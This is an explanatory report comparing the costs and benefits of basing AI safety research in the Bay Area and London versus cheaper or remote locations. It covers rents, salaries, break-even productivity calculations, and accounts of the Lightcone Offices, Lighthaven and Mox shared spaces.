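# Where to base AI safety research: Bay Area and London hubs compared with remote and lower-cost locations

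## Why alignment research is concentrated in the Bay Area and London

AI alignment research is the technical work of making AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and of finding out when they do not. Anthropic's web page *Alignment*, for example, describes a team that designs training meant to make the company's AI model, Claude, helpful, honest and harmless, and then tests whether the model stays honest and harmless across a wide range of circumstances. The broader field of AI safety also covers misuse, the security of AI systems and government policy.

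AI companies, nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR, university groups and a British government institute all do alignment research. Most of the technical work happens in London and the San Francisco Bay Area (San Francisco, Berkeley and the towns to the south). Rents and salaries are high in both, and the nonprofits rely mainly on grants, so paying for an expensive location leaves them less money for researchers and for compute, the computer time needed to run experiments on AI models. In return, they are close to AI companies, funders and other people doing the same work. Organisations have disagreed about whether this is worth the cost, and some have tried cheaper towns or having no office.

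Well over half of the philanthropic money for AI safety likely comes from Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, according to Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026). In 2026 Coefficient Giving expected to direct about $1 billion to AI projects from its main funding partner, Good Ventures, one of its staff wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026).

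*There should be more AI safety hubs*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, remarks in passing that money is not generally what holds AI safety back. That is true of the field as a whole, but much less true of a given nonprofit in a given year. The Coefficient Giving staff member listed reasons why an organisation that the funder rates well can still run short: it may want other donors, whose money is scarcer; its next project may be worthwhile but fall below the funder's bar; or nobody at Coefficient Giving may have had time to look at it again. For an organisation in any of those positions, a cheaper office immediately frees money for research.

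### How many people, and where

A September 2025 estimate put about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and about 500 in other safety work, such as policy research and advocacy. In 2022, the same author estimated 300 and 100. The author found organisations with an AI search tool, visited their websites and judged how many of their staff worked on safety. Readers objected that this counts staff at self-described safety organisations and misses academics who do similar research under another name.

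The estimate also looks low for the companies. It put Anthropic's total technical safety staff at 40. By April 2026 the company had around 60 safety researchers in London alone, according to Mobile World Live's *Anthropic unveils large London office expansion* (2026). Growth explains some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

No reliable newer count seems to exist. Zurek looked for one in late April 2026 and listed a 2026 headcount among the things someone should publish. The figure of 1,100 now seems far too low, because Zurek reports that between 2,000 and 2,500 people are expected to finish AI safety research fellowships during 2026. That is about twice the size of the entire field in 2025, though not all of them will stay.

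There is no good count of AI safety staff by city. *There should be more AI safety hubs* lists San Francisco, Berkeley, London, Oxford and Washington as the places with most of the talent, followed by Boston, Toronto, New York, Singapore and Cambridge, but gives no numbers. Washington is in the top group because of policy work, as people who work on American AI governance more or less have to live there or visit constantly. Without policy work, the top group is the Bay Area and London, plus Oxford, which is an hour from London by train.

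The 2025 estimate lists organisations without addresses, but some entries name a university. The groups at Cambridge, MIT, Harvard, New York University, George Washington, Massachusetts Amherst, Wisconsin and Peking account for 61 of the 620 technical staff, so at least roughly a tenth of the counted field works outside the Bay Area and London.

Published research is even more scattered. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, a study of the worldwide literature by a Georgetown University research group, found that nine of the ten leading institutions for AI safety articles were American and the other was Tsinghua University in Beijing. Carnegie Mellon, in Pittsburgh, ranked first for highly cited work. Of 954 safety papers accepted at two of the main machine-learning conferences in 2026, only 150 had a traceable link to a known safety organisation or funder. So although the dedicated organisations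 and company teams have gathered in the Bay Area and London, a good deal of research on the same problems happens in ordinary computer science departments elsewhere.

Zurek's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) sorts three years of AI safety and security vacancies from the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. The data aren't broken down by city, but they do show who is hiring.

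| Employer | Vacancies, March 2023 to March 2026 | Of which asked for research skills |
|---|---|---|
| Six AI companies | 645 | 239 |
| 53 nonprofits | 440 | 205 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 215 | 117 |
| Universities | 229 | 196 |

Nearly half of the company vacancies were in information security, so the companies have only a slight lead over the nonprofits in the research column. The British institute alone advertised more than half as many research posts as the 53 nonprofits together. Adverts are a rough guide, since one advert can cover several posts and many posts never reach a job board.

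### Donors first, then companies

The Bay Area's role in alignment research began when the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, moved to Silicon Valley in February 2005, a decade before OpenAI was founded. The institute said it moved to "stay in better contact with donors, and cultivate team members and additional collaborators", according to Ruby's *The SF Bay Area*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum. It is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, based in Berkeley.

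Other organizations later moved to the Bay Area too. GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Coefficient Giving later grew out of, finished moving from New York to San Francisco in February 2013. 80,000 Hours decided in May 2016 to move from Britain, had visas for its whole team by April 2017, and moved back in 2019.

By then people were arguing about whether newcomers should come at all. Supporters said moving was among the best things a person could do about the risks from AI, because it put them near employers and hundreds of possible collaborators. Critics described newcomers who were promised a community and found everyone trying to meet the same few well-connected people. The closest thing to evidence came from the Center for Applied Rationality, a Berkeley nonprofit that ran workshops on reasoning. In 2017 it reported that moving to the Bay Area because of the workshops was one of the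 strongest predictors of an increase in a participant's expected impact. This is weak evidence for moving, because the people willing to move were presumably the most motivated to begin with.

The AI companies would probably have drawn the work to the region anyway. Site Selection's *Bay Area Bonanza* includes a ranking of the 500 most highly valued AI firms, with 70 in San Francisco, another 52 in four towns to its south (Palo Alto, Mountain View, San Jose and Santa Clara), and 19 in London. Over the past two years, OpenAI and Anthropic have each leased roughly a million square feet of offices in San Francisco. Hong (2026) found in *The AI boom made San Francisco so crowded* that the city had more than 40% of open AI jobs in the United States.

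AI investment is more concentrated in the Bay Area than AI talent is. An older analysis, CSET's *AI Hubs in the United States*, found that the Bay Area had half of American AI investment but only about a quarter of current or future AI talent, and concluded that employers there would have to recruit from elsewhere. Many of the people a nonprofit based there wants to hire will likewise have to move first.

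The funder has stayed close as well. Jake Mendel, a programme officer for technical AI safety at Coefficient Giving, takes trainees in the Bay Area, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving* page. (MATS is a research training programme that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors.)

### London

London's concentration of alignment research started with DeepMind, which was founded there in 2010. Now called Google DeepMind, the company employs around 2,000 people in the UK, according to City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles* (2026). The number who work on safety is not public.

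The American companies came to London later and are now growing fast there. OpenAI opened its first office abroad in the city in 2023 (UKTN, *OpenAI names London as its next major research hub*, 2026). In February 2026 the company said London would become its largest research site outside San Francisco. It had only about 30 researchers there at the time (Tech.eu, *OpenAI to establish London as biggest research hub outside the US*, 2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the London researchers would be responsible for key components of the company's research, including developing models safely. By April OpenAI had around 200 staff in London, including non-researchers, and had taken a building at King's Cross with room for 544. The building is due to open in 2027 (RTÉ, *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027*).

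In the same month, Anthropic, which had more than 200 people in London, announced a new office there with space for 800. According to Capital Brief's *Anthropic announces major UK expansion amid Mythos testing*, the office is in the Knowledge Quarter, the district around King's Cross where OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta already have premises. Microsoft also has a London office for its AI division, and cited the city's talent pool when it announced plans for the office.

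In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both do safety research in London as well as at their San Francisco headquarters, and Google DeepMind is headquartered in London and also has staff in California. Only Anthropic's London safety team has a published size, about 60 researchers, which is large for the field. On the 2025 list, METR had 31 technical staff and Apollo Research, another nonprofit that tests AI models, had 19.

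The British government created the other large employer, the AI Safety Institute, in 2023 to test advanced models, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Fortune's *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (2025) covered the change of emphasis and its critics. The institute continued to support alignment research by creating the Alignment Project, a fund for independent researchers. OpenAI gave the fund $7.5 million, arguing in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that no single organisation can make advanced AI safe.

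Having the institute and the companies in one city does not guarantee cooperation between them. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute for testing, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). The institute had not thought London sufficient and had announced a San Francisco office, citing the Bay Area's technical talent and the chance to deal with AI companies headquartered in both cities, according to CoStar News's *British Government's AI Safety Branch Plans First US Hub in San Francisco*.

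### What an expensive city offers, and the alternatives

A hub is a city where many people and organisations work on AI safety. San Francisco and Berkeley are close enough to count as one hub. A shared office is a workplace that several organisations and individuals use, such as Constellation in Berkeley, Mox in San Francisco or the London Initiative for Safe AI.

Agglomeration is economists' term for the gain from being near others in the same line of work. On a street full of restaurants, an owner who loses a cook can quickly find another, and the cook can quickly find a new job. Alignment research has a labour market of this kind. *Apply to MATS 9.0*, an advertisement for the MATS training programme, reports more than 200 former trainees at organisations that include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK institute, Redwood Research, METR and Apollo Research, most of which have offices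 in one hub or both. A tenth of those who finished before 2025 had helped found a new organisation.

Knowledge spillover is useful knowledge that passes between people without anyone buying it or formally sharing it. For example, a researcher might hear over lunch that an experiment failed, months before anyone writes it up, if anyone does. Ruby quotes a member of the Bay Area community who felt that in-person discussions there were far ahead of what people wrote on their blogs. If that is still true, researchers elsewhere cannot catch up by reading.

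Both ideas are reasons to expect a benefit, but they don't show how large it is for a team of ten or whether a few visits a year would capture most of it.

A nonprofit has roughly four choices of location. It can settle in one expensive city. It can keep offices in two, as MATS does in Berkeley and London, which brings it near more companies and recruits but splits its staff. It can go somewhere cheap, as the founders of a residence for researchers did in Blackpool, a seaside town in the north of England. Or it can run a remote team, which gives up most chance meetings but can hire people who won't move to Berkeley, such as a mid-career engineer with a family and a mortgage in Denver.

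## What it costs to employ a researcher in each place

A researcher's all-in cost is everything the organisation spends on that person in a year: pay, payroll taxes, a desk, meals, travel, visa fees and compute. Pay is usually the largest item, and it varies most from city to city. Office rent and catering also vary, but they are small by comparison. Compute and software cost nearly the same everywhere, because researchers in Houston and San Francisco rent the same cloud machines at the same prices.

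Payroll tax differs more between countries than within them. An American employer in any state pays 6.2% of salary for Social Security, up to a ceiling of $184,500 in 2026, plus 1.45% of the whole salary for Medicare. On $350,000 that is about $16,500, or just under 5%. A British employer pays 15% of everything above £5,000, which on a similar salary is about three times as much. But American employers usually buy health insurance for their staff, which British employers mostly don't need to do.

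The location premium is the extra total cost of employing someone in the same role in an expensive city rather than a cheaper one. Employers rarely pay their staff's rent directly, so housing affects the premium through salaries.

### Home rents

Published rents for San Francisco in 2026 range from about $3,100 to $4,600 a month, largely because the sources count different homes. The listings company Zumper put the median asking rent for one-bedroom homes on the market in November at $4,410, 26% more than a year earlier, according to Wang (2026), in *加州4城市躋身全美十大租金最高城市*. Zumper's data come mainly from newer, larger buildings, as the local news site SFist (2026) pointed out.

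Hong gave an average asking rent of $4,600 in August, using data from Zillow, another listings company. Hong described this as the average for the metropolitan area, but it is probably for the city alone. It had risen by more than $1,000 in a year, or over 27%, whereas *Housing demand finds a new home in rentals, up 19.2%* (Ng, 2026), a Zillow report on metropolitan areas, put San Francisco's increase at 11.8%. *What's the average rent in San Francisco, CA?* (2026), from Zillow-owned Trulia, gives a similar August average for the city, $4,499, which includes houses and larger apartments.

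Other sources report much lower rents. Apartment List's *San Francisco Rent Report* (2026) had a median of $3,446 in June for homes of all sizes, and Apartments.com had an average of $3,429 for the same month, according to Bisnow's *While U.S. Apartment Rents Stall, San Francisco Market Accelerates*. Rentometer's *Average Rent in San Francisco County* (2026) put one-bedrooms at $3,070 in November. A new recruit who wants a modern apartment to themselves should probably expect to pay about $4,400, and one willing to search older buildings might pay closer to $3,000. Even Apartment List's San Francisco median is two and a half times the national median of $1,375 in its *National Rent Report*.

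Berkeley is in the same hub as San Francisco but is much cheaper. *Market Medians* (Eberhart, 2026), a memo to the city's rent board, uses the starting rents that landlords register and gives a median of $2,280 for one-bedroom tenancies that began in 2025. The median for the last quarter was $2,650, but from only 316 new tenancies of all sizes. The Berkeley Rent Board is also checking its 2025 data for errors, according to its *Data & Reports* page. Two commercial sites have similar figures for one-bedrooms. Trulia's *What's the average rent in Berkeley, CA?* (2026) gives $2,295 for May 2026, and Rentometer's *Average Rent in Berkeley, CA* (2026) gives $2,183 for November. A one-bedroom in Berkeley costs 29% less than one in San Francisco on Rentometer's figures and 47% less on Trulia's.

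Long-standing Berkeley tenants pay even less, because the city limits how fast landlords can raise a sitting tenant's rent. The median rent for one-bedroom tenancies that began between 1999 and 2005 is $1,336 a month. But tenants who moved in between 2016 and 2020 pay almost as much as newcomers, so rent control saves little for most people who came to Berkeley to work on AI safety.

The best figures for London come from Britain's statistics office, the ONS, which put the average monthly private rent there at £2,350 in October 2026, or about $3,050 at an assumed $1.30 to the pound. That average covers homes of every size and includes tenants who moved in years ago, so it isn't comparable with Zumper's asking rents, and a newcomer would probably pay more for the same home. The average was £793 in the North East, the cheapest English region, and £1,956 in Oxford, the most expensive local area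 outside London and only 17% cheaper than London.

| Place | Monthly rent | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | $4,410 | Median asking rent, one-bedroom, November 2026 |
| Berkeley | $2,280 | Median agreed rent, one-bedroom, new tenancies in 2025 |
| Chicago area | $2,163 | Typical market rent, all homes, September 2026 |
| Houston area | $1,638 | Typical market rent, all homes, September 2026 |
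| London | £2,350 | Average rent, all homes, new and existing tenants, October 2026 |
| North East England | £793 | Average rent, all homes, new and existing tenants, October 2026 |

The Chicago and Houston figures are from Ng. *San Francisco Rents Spike 22% in a Year* (Maglione, 2026) describes a tech worker from Chicago who was looking for a home in San Francisco with her boyfriend. After six months they still had none, although they had raised their limit for two bedrooms to $6,500 a month, nearly twice their original budget. Friends in Illinois rented good homes for less than half as much.

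### Offices and meals

Landlords in San Francisco were asking an average of $72.68 per square foot a year for offices in the third quarter of 2026, when 29.3% of the city's office space was vacant, according to PwC's *San Francisco*, a market profile. Rents can be high despite the vacancies because most of the empty space is in less desirable buildings. Vacancy was 13.4% in the best downtown towers and 35.2% in the lowest tier. In Mission Bay, the most competitive district, vacancy was 8.5% and the asking rent was $125.70. A nonprofit that will accept an ordinary downtown building can probably still bargain. That may not last, because AI companies account for 29% of the space that tenants are looking for, and vacancy will fall to about 25% once tenants move into offices they have already leased.

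If each researcher needs 150 square feet, including a share of the meeting rooms and kitchen, a desk costs about $10,900 a year at the San Francisco average and $18,900 in Mission Bay. List prices in Berkeley in 2023 were around $39 to $45 per square foot, or roughly $5,900 to $6,800 a desk.

Food can cost almost as much as the desk. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, and FAR.AI, a research nonprofit with an office in Berkeley, both cater lunch and dinner every day. If meals cost $40 a day for 230 working days, that is $9,200 a year. A desk and meals in San Francisco then cost about $20,000 a year, or about 5% of the cost of a well-paid researcher, so even a large difference in office rents changes the total very little.

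### Advertised pay

In June 2026 METR advertised research posts in Berkeley at a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000, and was open to paying exceptional researchers much more. In 2024 it offered research engineers $180,000 to $420,000. The job titles are not identical, but the bottom of the range rose 39% and the top 7%.

FAR.AI has advertised for a senior research engineer at $150,000 to $250,000, with a choice of Berkeley or remote work. The top of that range is the bottom of METR's. Staff at both offices face the same rents, so something other than the cost of living must account for much of the difference. FAR.AI's advert may be older than METR's, and the two organisations do different research.

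Higher rent raises pay, because an employer who wants to leave a researcher equally well off has to cover both the extra rent and the tax on the extra salary. When tax takes 40% of each extra dollar, an extra dollar of rent requires $1.67 of extra salary. Rent is about $2,770 a month higher in San Francisco, using Zumper's figure, than in Houston, using Zillow's, and covering that difference takes about $55,000 a year in salary. That probably overstates the difference, because the San Francisco figure leans towards newer buildings. Rent Tracker's *Rent Inflation in San Francisco, CA* (2026), a third-party copy of Zillow's index, put San Francisco rent at $3,258 a month in May. On that index, the gap with Houston is $1,620 a month, which takes about $32,000 a year in salary to cover.

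Competition from AI companies also raises pay, independently of local rents. METR's *Careers* page offers "Base salaries competitive with top AI labs", which ties the nonprofit's pay to what the companies offer rather than to rents in Berkeley. Its pay for security staff also suggests the effect of competition. METR's August 2026 advert *Platform Engineer, Application Security* offers $328,000 to $579,000, about 30% more than its research posts at both ends of the range. Rent doesn't explain the difference, since security engineers and researchers pay the same rents, but demand from AI companies might, because nearly half of their safety and security vacancies in recent years were in information security.

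A nonprofit that matches AI companies' base salaries still pays less overall, because it has no shares to give. Hong reported an estimate by the property firm Redfin that current and former OpenAI employees could have $135 billion in equity after tax if the company reached its expected valuation, and Anthropic employees another $63 billion. Together, those sums would buy nearly a third of the homes in the San Francisco metropolitan area by value.

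This wealth also pushes up rents, and little new housing is being built. Only about 300 market-rate apartments were under construction in San Francisco when Bisnow reported on the market, and a local property adviser thought rents would have to rise another 20% to 30% before developers could build at scale. San Francisco nonprofits therefore have to pay enough both to keep staff from leaving for AI companies and to help them compete with AI company employees for apartments.

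Moving to a cheaper city removes the extra rent but only some of the competition for researchers. A researcher in Houston can still accept an offer from Anthropic and move to San Francisco. The employer can more easily pay less if the researcher is determined to stay in Houston, where far fewer companies would bid for the same skills. A nonprofit that moves from San Francisco to London will still compete with Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which are all hiring there.

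### Whether remote staff earn less

A nonprofit that lets people work from anywhere saves little if it pays them all San Francisco salaries. There is little public evidence on how much pay varies by location. FAR.AI's advert for a *Senior Communications Manager*, open to people in Berkeley or working remotely in American time zones, offers $125,000 to $175,000 "depending on experience/location", with no separate range for remote staff. If location accounted for the whole range, the pay gap between locations would be $50,000, close to the higher of the two estimates based on rent. The true gap is presumably smaller, because experience also affects pay.

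METR provides little basis for comparing employment costs across locations because it wants most of its staff in Berkeley. It prefers technical staff to work there in person but doesn't entirely rule out remote work.

A remote team saves on office costs, whatever salaries it pays. Doing without desks and catered meals would save about $20,000 a person in San Francisco. Travel to four team meetings a year would use $8,000 of that, assuming each trip costs $2,000.

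### The break-even gain

Suppose a nonprofit has a fixed budget and wants to get as much research as possible for it. A researcher costs C₁ a year in the expensive city and C₂ in the cheaper one, and produces Q₁ in the first and Q₂ in the second. The expensive city is the better buy if it yields more research per dollar:

Q₁ / C₁ > Q₂ / C₂, or equivalently Q₁ / Q₂ > C₁ / C₂

The break-even gain is the increase in output needed to offset the higher cost of a location. It equals C₁ / C₂ − 1, where C₁ is the cost of employing a researcher in the more expensive city and C₂ is the cost in the cheaper one. If those costs are $300,000 and $220,000, the researcher has to produce about 36% more in the expensive city to break even.

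Now add compute, which costs the same amount, K, in both places. The break-even gain becomes:

(C₁ − C₂) / (C₂ + K)

Raising K doesn't change the location premium, but it increases the total cost that the premium is divided by. With $100,000 of compute for each researcher, the costs are $400,000 in the expensive location and $320,000 in the cheaper one, and the break-even gain falls from 36% to 25%. An organisation that spends most of its money on compute can't fund many more researchers by saving on salaries, so it has less reason to leave an expensive city.

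A San Francisco nonprofit that pays a researcher $350,000, the middle of METR's range, also spends $16,500 on payroll tax, $10,900 on a desk and $9,200 on meals, which brings the cost to about $387,000 before compute. If it employed the same person in Houston, with the same spending on meals and half as much on the office, it would save about $5,450. Any further saving would depend on the salary it paid there.

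| Salary in Houston | All-in cost before compute | Break-even gain, no compute | With $100,000 of compute | With $400,000 of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $350,000 (no change) | $381,000 | 1% | 1% | under 1% |
| $295,000 (lower by the rent difference) | $325,000 | 19% | 15% | 9% |
| $250,000 (lower by rent and state income tax) | $280,000 | 38% | 28% | 16% |

The last row accounts for state income tax. Texas has none, while California takes more than 9% of each extra dollar at this salary. A researcher earning roughly $250,000 in Houston would be about as well off as one earning $350,000 in San Francisco, but might not accept the lower salary, especially if an AI company is offering more.

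If the nonprofit keeps the salary at $350,000, the researcher needs to be only 1% more productive in San Francisco to justify the extra cost. The percentages in the other two rows are large enough that either location could be the better choice. They leave out health insurance and pensions, which would add similar amounts on both sides and so reduce the percentages slightly. Travel would reduce them too. If the Houston researcher visited San Francisco four times a year at $2,000 a trip, the 38% would become 34%.

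### Where the formula fails

The main difficulty is that nobody can measure a researcher's output accurately enough for the measurement to be useful. Papers are easy to count, but one important finding can be worth more than ten ordinary papers, and it may take years to learn which findings are important. A nonprofit with ten researchers could therefore become 15% less productive after moving to Houston without ever finding out.

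The formula also compares the same person in two places, but that person may be available in only one of them. If the best candidate for a post is settled in Denver and won't move, the nonprofit is choosing between that candidate and the best one it can get in Berkeley. The difference between the two people could easily be larger than anything in the table. If the nonprofit moved an existing team, some members would resign instead of relocating, and it would have to find and train their replacements.

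Finally, these comparisons assume a fixed budget. Saving $107,000 a year on a researcher (the last row of the table) is useful only if the nonprofit can spend the money on something nearly as good, such as another researcher. If it can't find another suitable person, or has nobody to manage them, the relevant comparison is between the extra cost and the value of the extra research. Suppose a funder values a researcher's work in Houston at $1 million a year. San Francisco would then have to improve that work by only about 11% to repay the $107,000, compared with 38% under a fixed budget. A nonprofit with plenty of money and few good applicants can therefore justify an expensive city much more easily than one that is turning good applicants away for lack of funds.

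## The Lightcone Offices and Mox: two Bay Area spaces with published accounts

A nonprofit with its own office in San Francisco spends about $20,000 a year on each person's desk and meals. Small teams and independent researchers often use a shared office instead, and two in the Bay Area have published figures that show the cost. The Lightcone Offices in Berkeley provided free desks and food from August 2021 to March 2023. Mox, which opened in San Francisco in February 2025, charges most of its users.

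### What the Lightcone Offices cost

Each month, Lightcone, the nonprofit that runs the LessWrong forum, paid about $70,000 in rent for the Berkeley office, $35,000 for food and drink and $5,000 for contractors. Staff time spent on the office was worth about another $75,000 a year, bringing the total to roughly $116,000 a month, or $1.4 million a year. Three organisations had their main office there (FAR.AI, AI Impacts and Encultured), and independent researchers and trainees from the MATS programme also used the space.

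The office cost at least $186,000 a month during the five or six months when Lightcone rented a second floor. Rent was around $140,000 of that, and higher food costs would add to the total. A LessWrong commenter's estimate of $185,000 a month is close to this only by coincidence, because it treated the yearly staff cost as a monthly one. Ben Pace, who helped run the office, guessed that Lightcone had spent close to $3 million on it overall, or about $150,000 a month over the 20 months it was open. Furniture added perhaps $136,000, and Lightcone expected to reuse about half of it.

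Lightcone says it paid about one and a half times as much rent as it needed to. It chose a WeWork, which rents out furnished offices on short terms, because it wanted to find out quickly whether anyone would come, and the office opened within three weeks. Lightcone then spent about a year deciding where to go next, and often wanted to be able to leave within two months. An ordinary lease would have committed it for one or two years, but would have saved about $23,000 a month, or a fifth of the running cost.

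### Why it closed

The office closed largely because Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone, had come to doubt that it was doing any good. An office that makes people more productive is worth having only if their work helps, and he thought there was a real chance that the work did harm. Money had little to do with the closure, since Pace expected that Coefficient Giving would have been willing to keep paying.

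His evidence was mostly about the wider community of people worried about AI, who he thought had played a large part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He also guessed that research on training AI models from people's ratings of their answers, which many regarded as safety work, had made AI easier to sell and so attracted investment. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its charitable fund had donated to Lightcone, and its founder, who was later convicted of fraud, was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. After the collapse, Habryka no longer wanted to keep "pouring gas into this existing engine", as he put it in Lightcone's closing announcement.

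Both men were also unhappy about how they had chosen who could use the office. They invited people whose work they respected and people in good standing in the movement, such as those with widely read research or a major grant. They turned away people who had broken serious norms or who they thought others would find repellent. Pace wrote that good standing had dominated his choices in the last year, though he no longer believed it was a sign of good work or good motives. Habryka had given in to pressure to exclude interesting but socially awkward people, and thought this was probably a terrible mistake. One user told Pace that they often couldn't tell whether a newcomer was interested in some research or trying to learn how to get rewarded.

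Pace thought that few new projects came from collaborations at the office, except between people who already had a long history. He named some other exceptions, including a series of mathematics talks and some teams studying how training shapes an AI model's values. If he was right, the office produced little of the benefit from chance meetings that is supposed to justify an expensive city. But this is one organiser's impression, and his own interviews partly contradicted his gloomier view of the office. Before it closed, he interviewed the heads of the three resident organisations and 13 other users for about 45 minutes each. He learned of several good effects that he hadn't known about, which left him more hopeful about projects of this kind.

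Habryka also reported that many alignment researchers found it hard to think clearly in Berkeley's social environment, and that many said they thought better after getting away from it. He didn't know whether evidence would support this. People who had left would want to believe they had chosen well, and those who thought better in Berkeley had no reason to mention it. He also suspected that part of his own unhappiness was ordinary dislike of seeing a community he had known for years become more professional.

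Lightcone also had a practical reason, as it was renovating a hotel elsewhere in Berkeley and Pace thought he needed to spend at least a fifth of his week, ideally half, in any office he was responsible for.

### What users and commenters replied

Several commenters thought that most of Habryka's complaints had nothing to do with an office. One asked how a room of desks in Berkeley contributed to companies training AI models on internet data. The same commenter added that some projects could still be worth supporting even if the community did harm overall, and that the announcement contained little about the office's benefits. Habryka had also claimed that a substantial fraction of alignment researchers mainly wanted to make the field look legitimate. One person replied to Lightcone that most of the field seemed to be simply trying to make progress.

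Another commenter believed that within a few weeks the resident organisations had raised money for a new office from Lightcone's funders. FAR.AI soon had its own office in Berkeley. If the commenter was right, closing the Lightcone Offices saved the funders much less than $116,000 a month.

One critic compared the office with spending the same money in Europe. If 30 people worked at the office full time and each would have been a third less productive without it, the office added ten months of one person's work every month. The critic thought that $185,000 a month could instead pay for the salary, lodging and desks of 50 people in Europe who would not otherwise be doing such research, or $3,700 each. At the corrected cost of $116,000, the number falls to 31. Those 31 people would still do about three times as many months of work as the office added, so the two options are equal if a month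 of work by a typical user of the Berkeley office is worth about three months of work by a European recruit.

Pace thought the problem was the quality of the work. He replied that it would be easy to find 50 people willing to take the money, but much harder to get them to do specific and difficult things. Even among MATS trainees, he said, only a few had written great posts. He believed free offices were worthwhile only where good teams were already working on good projects.

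The critic's figures of 30 users and a one-third gain are guesses, and so is the price of $3,700 a month ($44,400 a year). That price is about a ninth of what a San Francisco nonprofit spends on a well-paid researcher, so the choice depends much more on whom the money would attract than on the price of the office.

### Lighthaven

Lightcone had planned to move the office to the Rose Garden Inn, a hotel it was renovating. It had bought the hotel with a loan of about $16.5 million from Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who donates heavily to work on AI risk. Instead of moving the office there, it turned the hotel into Lighthaven, a campus of about 30,000 square feet for conferences and residential programmes. Only 10 to 20 people work there permanently, including Lightcone's staff, whereas more than 100 had more or less permanent access to the old office. Lighthaven therefore does little to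 replace the old office for researchers who need somewhere to work every day.

The renovation cost $7 million to $8 million, partly because of water damage and mould. Habryka later compared the cost of buying with that of renting. Apart from the mortgage, Lighthaven had used about $3 million of grants for renovation and lost $1.5 million on operations. Keeping the old office for the same period would have cost about $2 million, so Lighthaven had cost $2.5 million more, assuming the property was worth its $20 million mortgage. Habryka thought a buyer who wanted an ordinary hotel might pay only $15 million, which would raise the difference to $7.5 million.

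Lighthaven now earns almost enough to cover its costs. In 2025 it cost $3.6 million to run and earned $3.2 million, according to Lightcone, and donors covered the remaining $400,000. The cost included $1 million in mortgage interest, more than a year's rent on one floor of the old office. Without that interest, the campus would have made a surplus of $600,000.

Because Lightcone owns Lighthaven, the campus is tied to the rest of the organisation's finances. LessWrong and Lightcone's other projects earn little and used another $1.7 million of donations in 2025. Lightcone also had to pay $1 million of interest deferred from 2024. In December 2025 it warned that if it raised less than $1.4 million, it would probably shut down and start to sell Lighthaven, although the campus was close to breaking even. A tenant could give notice, but Lightcone would have to find a buyer for an unusual building.

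The other big change was that Lightcone charged for the space. Lightcone's *The Lighthaven Campus is open for bookings* describes prices that split the difference between Lightcone's costs and the value the customer gets, so customers whose alternatives are expensive may pay more than the listed price. Habryka said he had concluded from both projects that he should charge whenever possible, even if that prevented some arrangements that would have benefited everyone. He found that charging made the social dynamics much less "weird and sycophantic". That seems plausible, since people who pay for a room have less need to impress their host than people who depend on an invitation. However, Lighthaven also has different users from the old office, and they do different things there, so charging may not explain all of the improvement.

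### Mox

Austin Chen, in *Mox, a coworking & events space in SF*, asked why the shared offices for AI safety were all in Berkeley when so much of the important work on AI happened in San Francisco. Chen runs Manifund, a website through which donors fund charitable projects. He had asked the people running Constellation, Lighthaven and FAR Labs, another Berkeley shared office. They agreed that San Francisco should have something similar and hoped somebody else would set it up. One reader of Chen's announcement commented that people travel between the two cities less than one might expect.

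Chen doubted that a shared office could be a good business. In the announcement, Chen wrote that most of the benefit probably goes to the tenants, and listed several similar places that had failed or were failing, including the Lightcone Offices and Solaris. Solaris was the previous tenant of Mox's building and left behind furniture and fittings worth $100,000 to $200,000. Chen expected donors to cover 20% to 50% of Mox's costs.

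By early 2026 Mox occupied all four floors of the building, which had 40,000 square feet and room for more than 300 desks. It had 183 members and 15 private offices, and 50 to 80 people came on a typical working day. It cost about $130,000 a month to run and brought in about $100,000, so donors covered the remaining 23% of the cost.

The building accounted for 35% to 40% of the costs, or $14 to $16 per square foot a year. That is about a fifth of the average asking rent in San Francisco. An office in an expensive city can evidently be cheap if the tenant accepts a less desirable location. But in a strategy note, Mox describes the neighbourhood as rundown and too far from many of the AI companies to walk, which is a drawback for an office that opened in San Francisco to be near them. Mox asked in the note whether it should move or open a second site. METR was then considering offices very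 close to the AI companies, in the financial district.

A desk at Mox costs $800 a month, or $9,600 a year, including furniture and internet. That is slightly less than the average San Francisco desk, which costs $10,900 a year in rent alone. A private office for four people starts at $3,200 a month. Members without their own desk pay less, and one reported paying $280 a month in 2025. Mox subsidises meals, but members still pay part of the cost.

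Mox lets staff of partner organisations work there free twice a month, and 144 people had joined that scheme by early 2026. Most community events are free or cheap to hold. Mox usually charges $10 to $25 per person per hour for large private events, according to its *Running a Large Event*.

### The trouble with paying tenants

Charging spares an office some of the awkward decisions Lightcone had to make about whom to invite, but it also makes the office depend on people who can pay. Chen wrote in 2026 that Mox's staff spent much of their time "chasing random opportunities to pay our bills", such as leasing offices to technology start-ups. According to the strategy note, Mox had a lower density of AI safety organisations than Constellation and was doing badly at one of its original aims, giving AI company staff somewhere to work on evenings and weekends.

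Joel Becker, a METR researcher who lived with Chen and with Mox's director, supported the office but raised a similar concern on Mox's fundraising page. He wanted it to do more to bring in AI company staff, such as by hosting happy hours for them. He had also helped run a METR programming contest at Mox, and thought there was about a 50% chance it wouldn't have happened without the space. He said the contest wasn't very helpful in the end, which he blamed on METR. Mox hosted 377 events in its first year, and this was among those that most clearly depended on the space. The contest's limited value shows why counting events is a poor way to judge an office.

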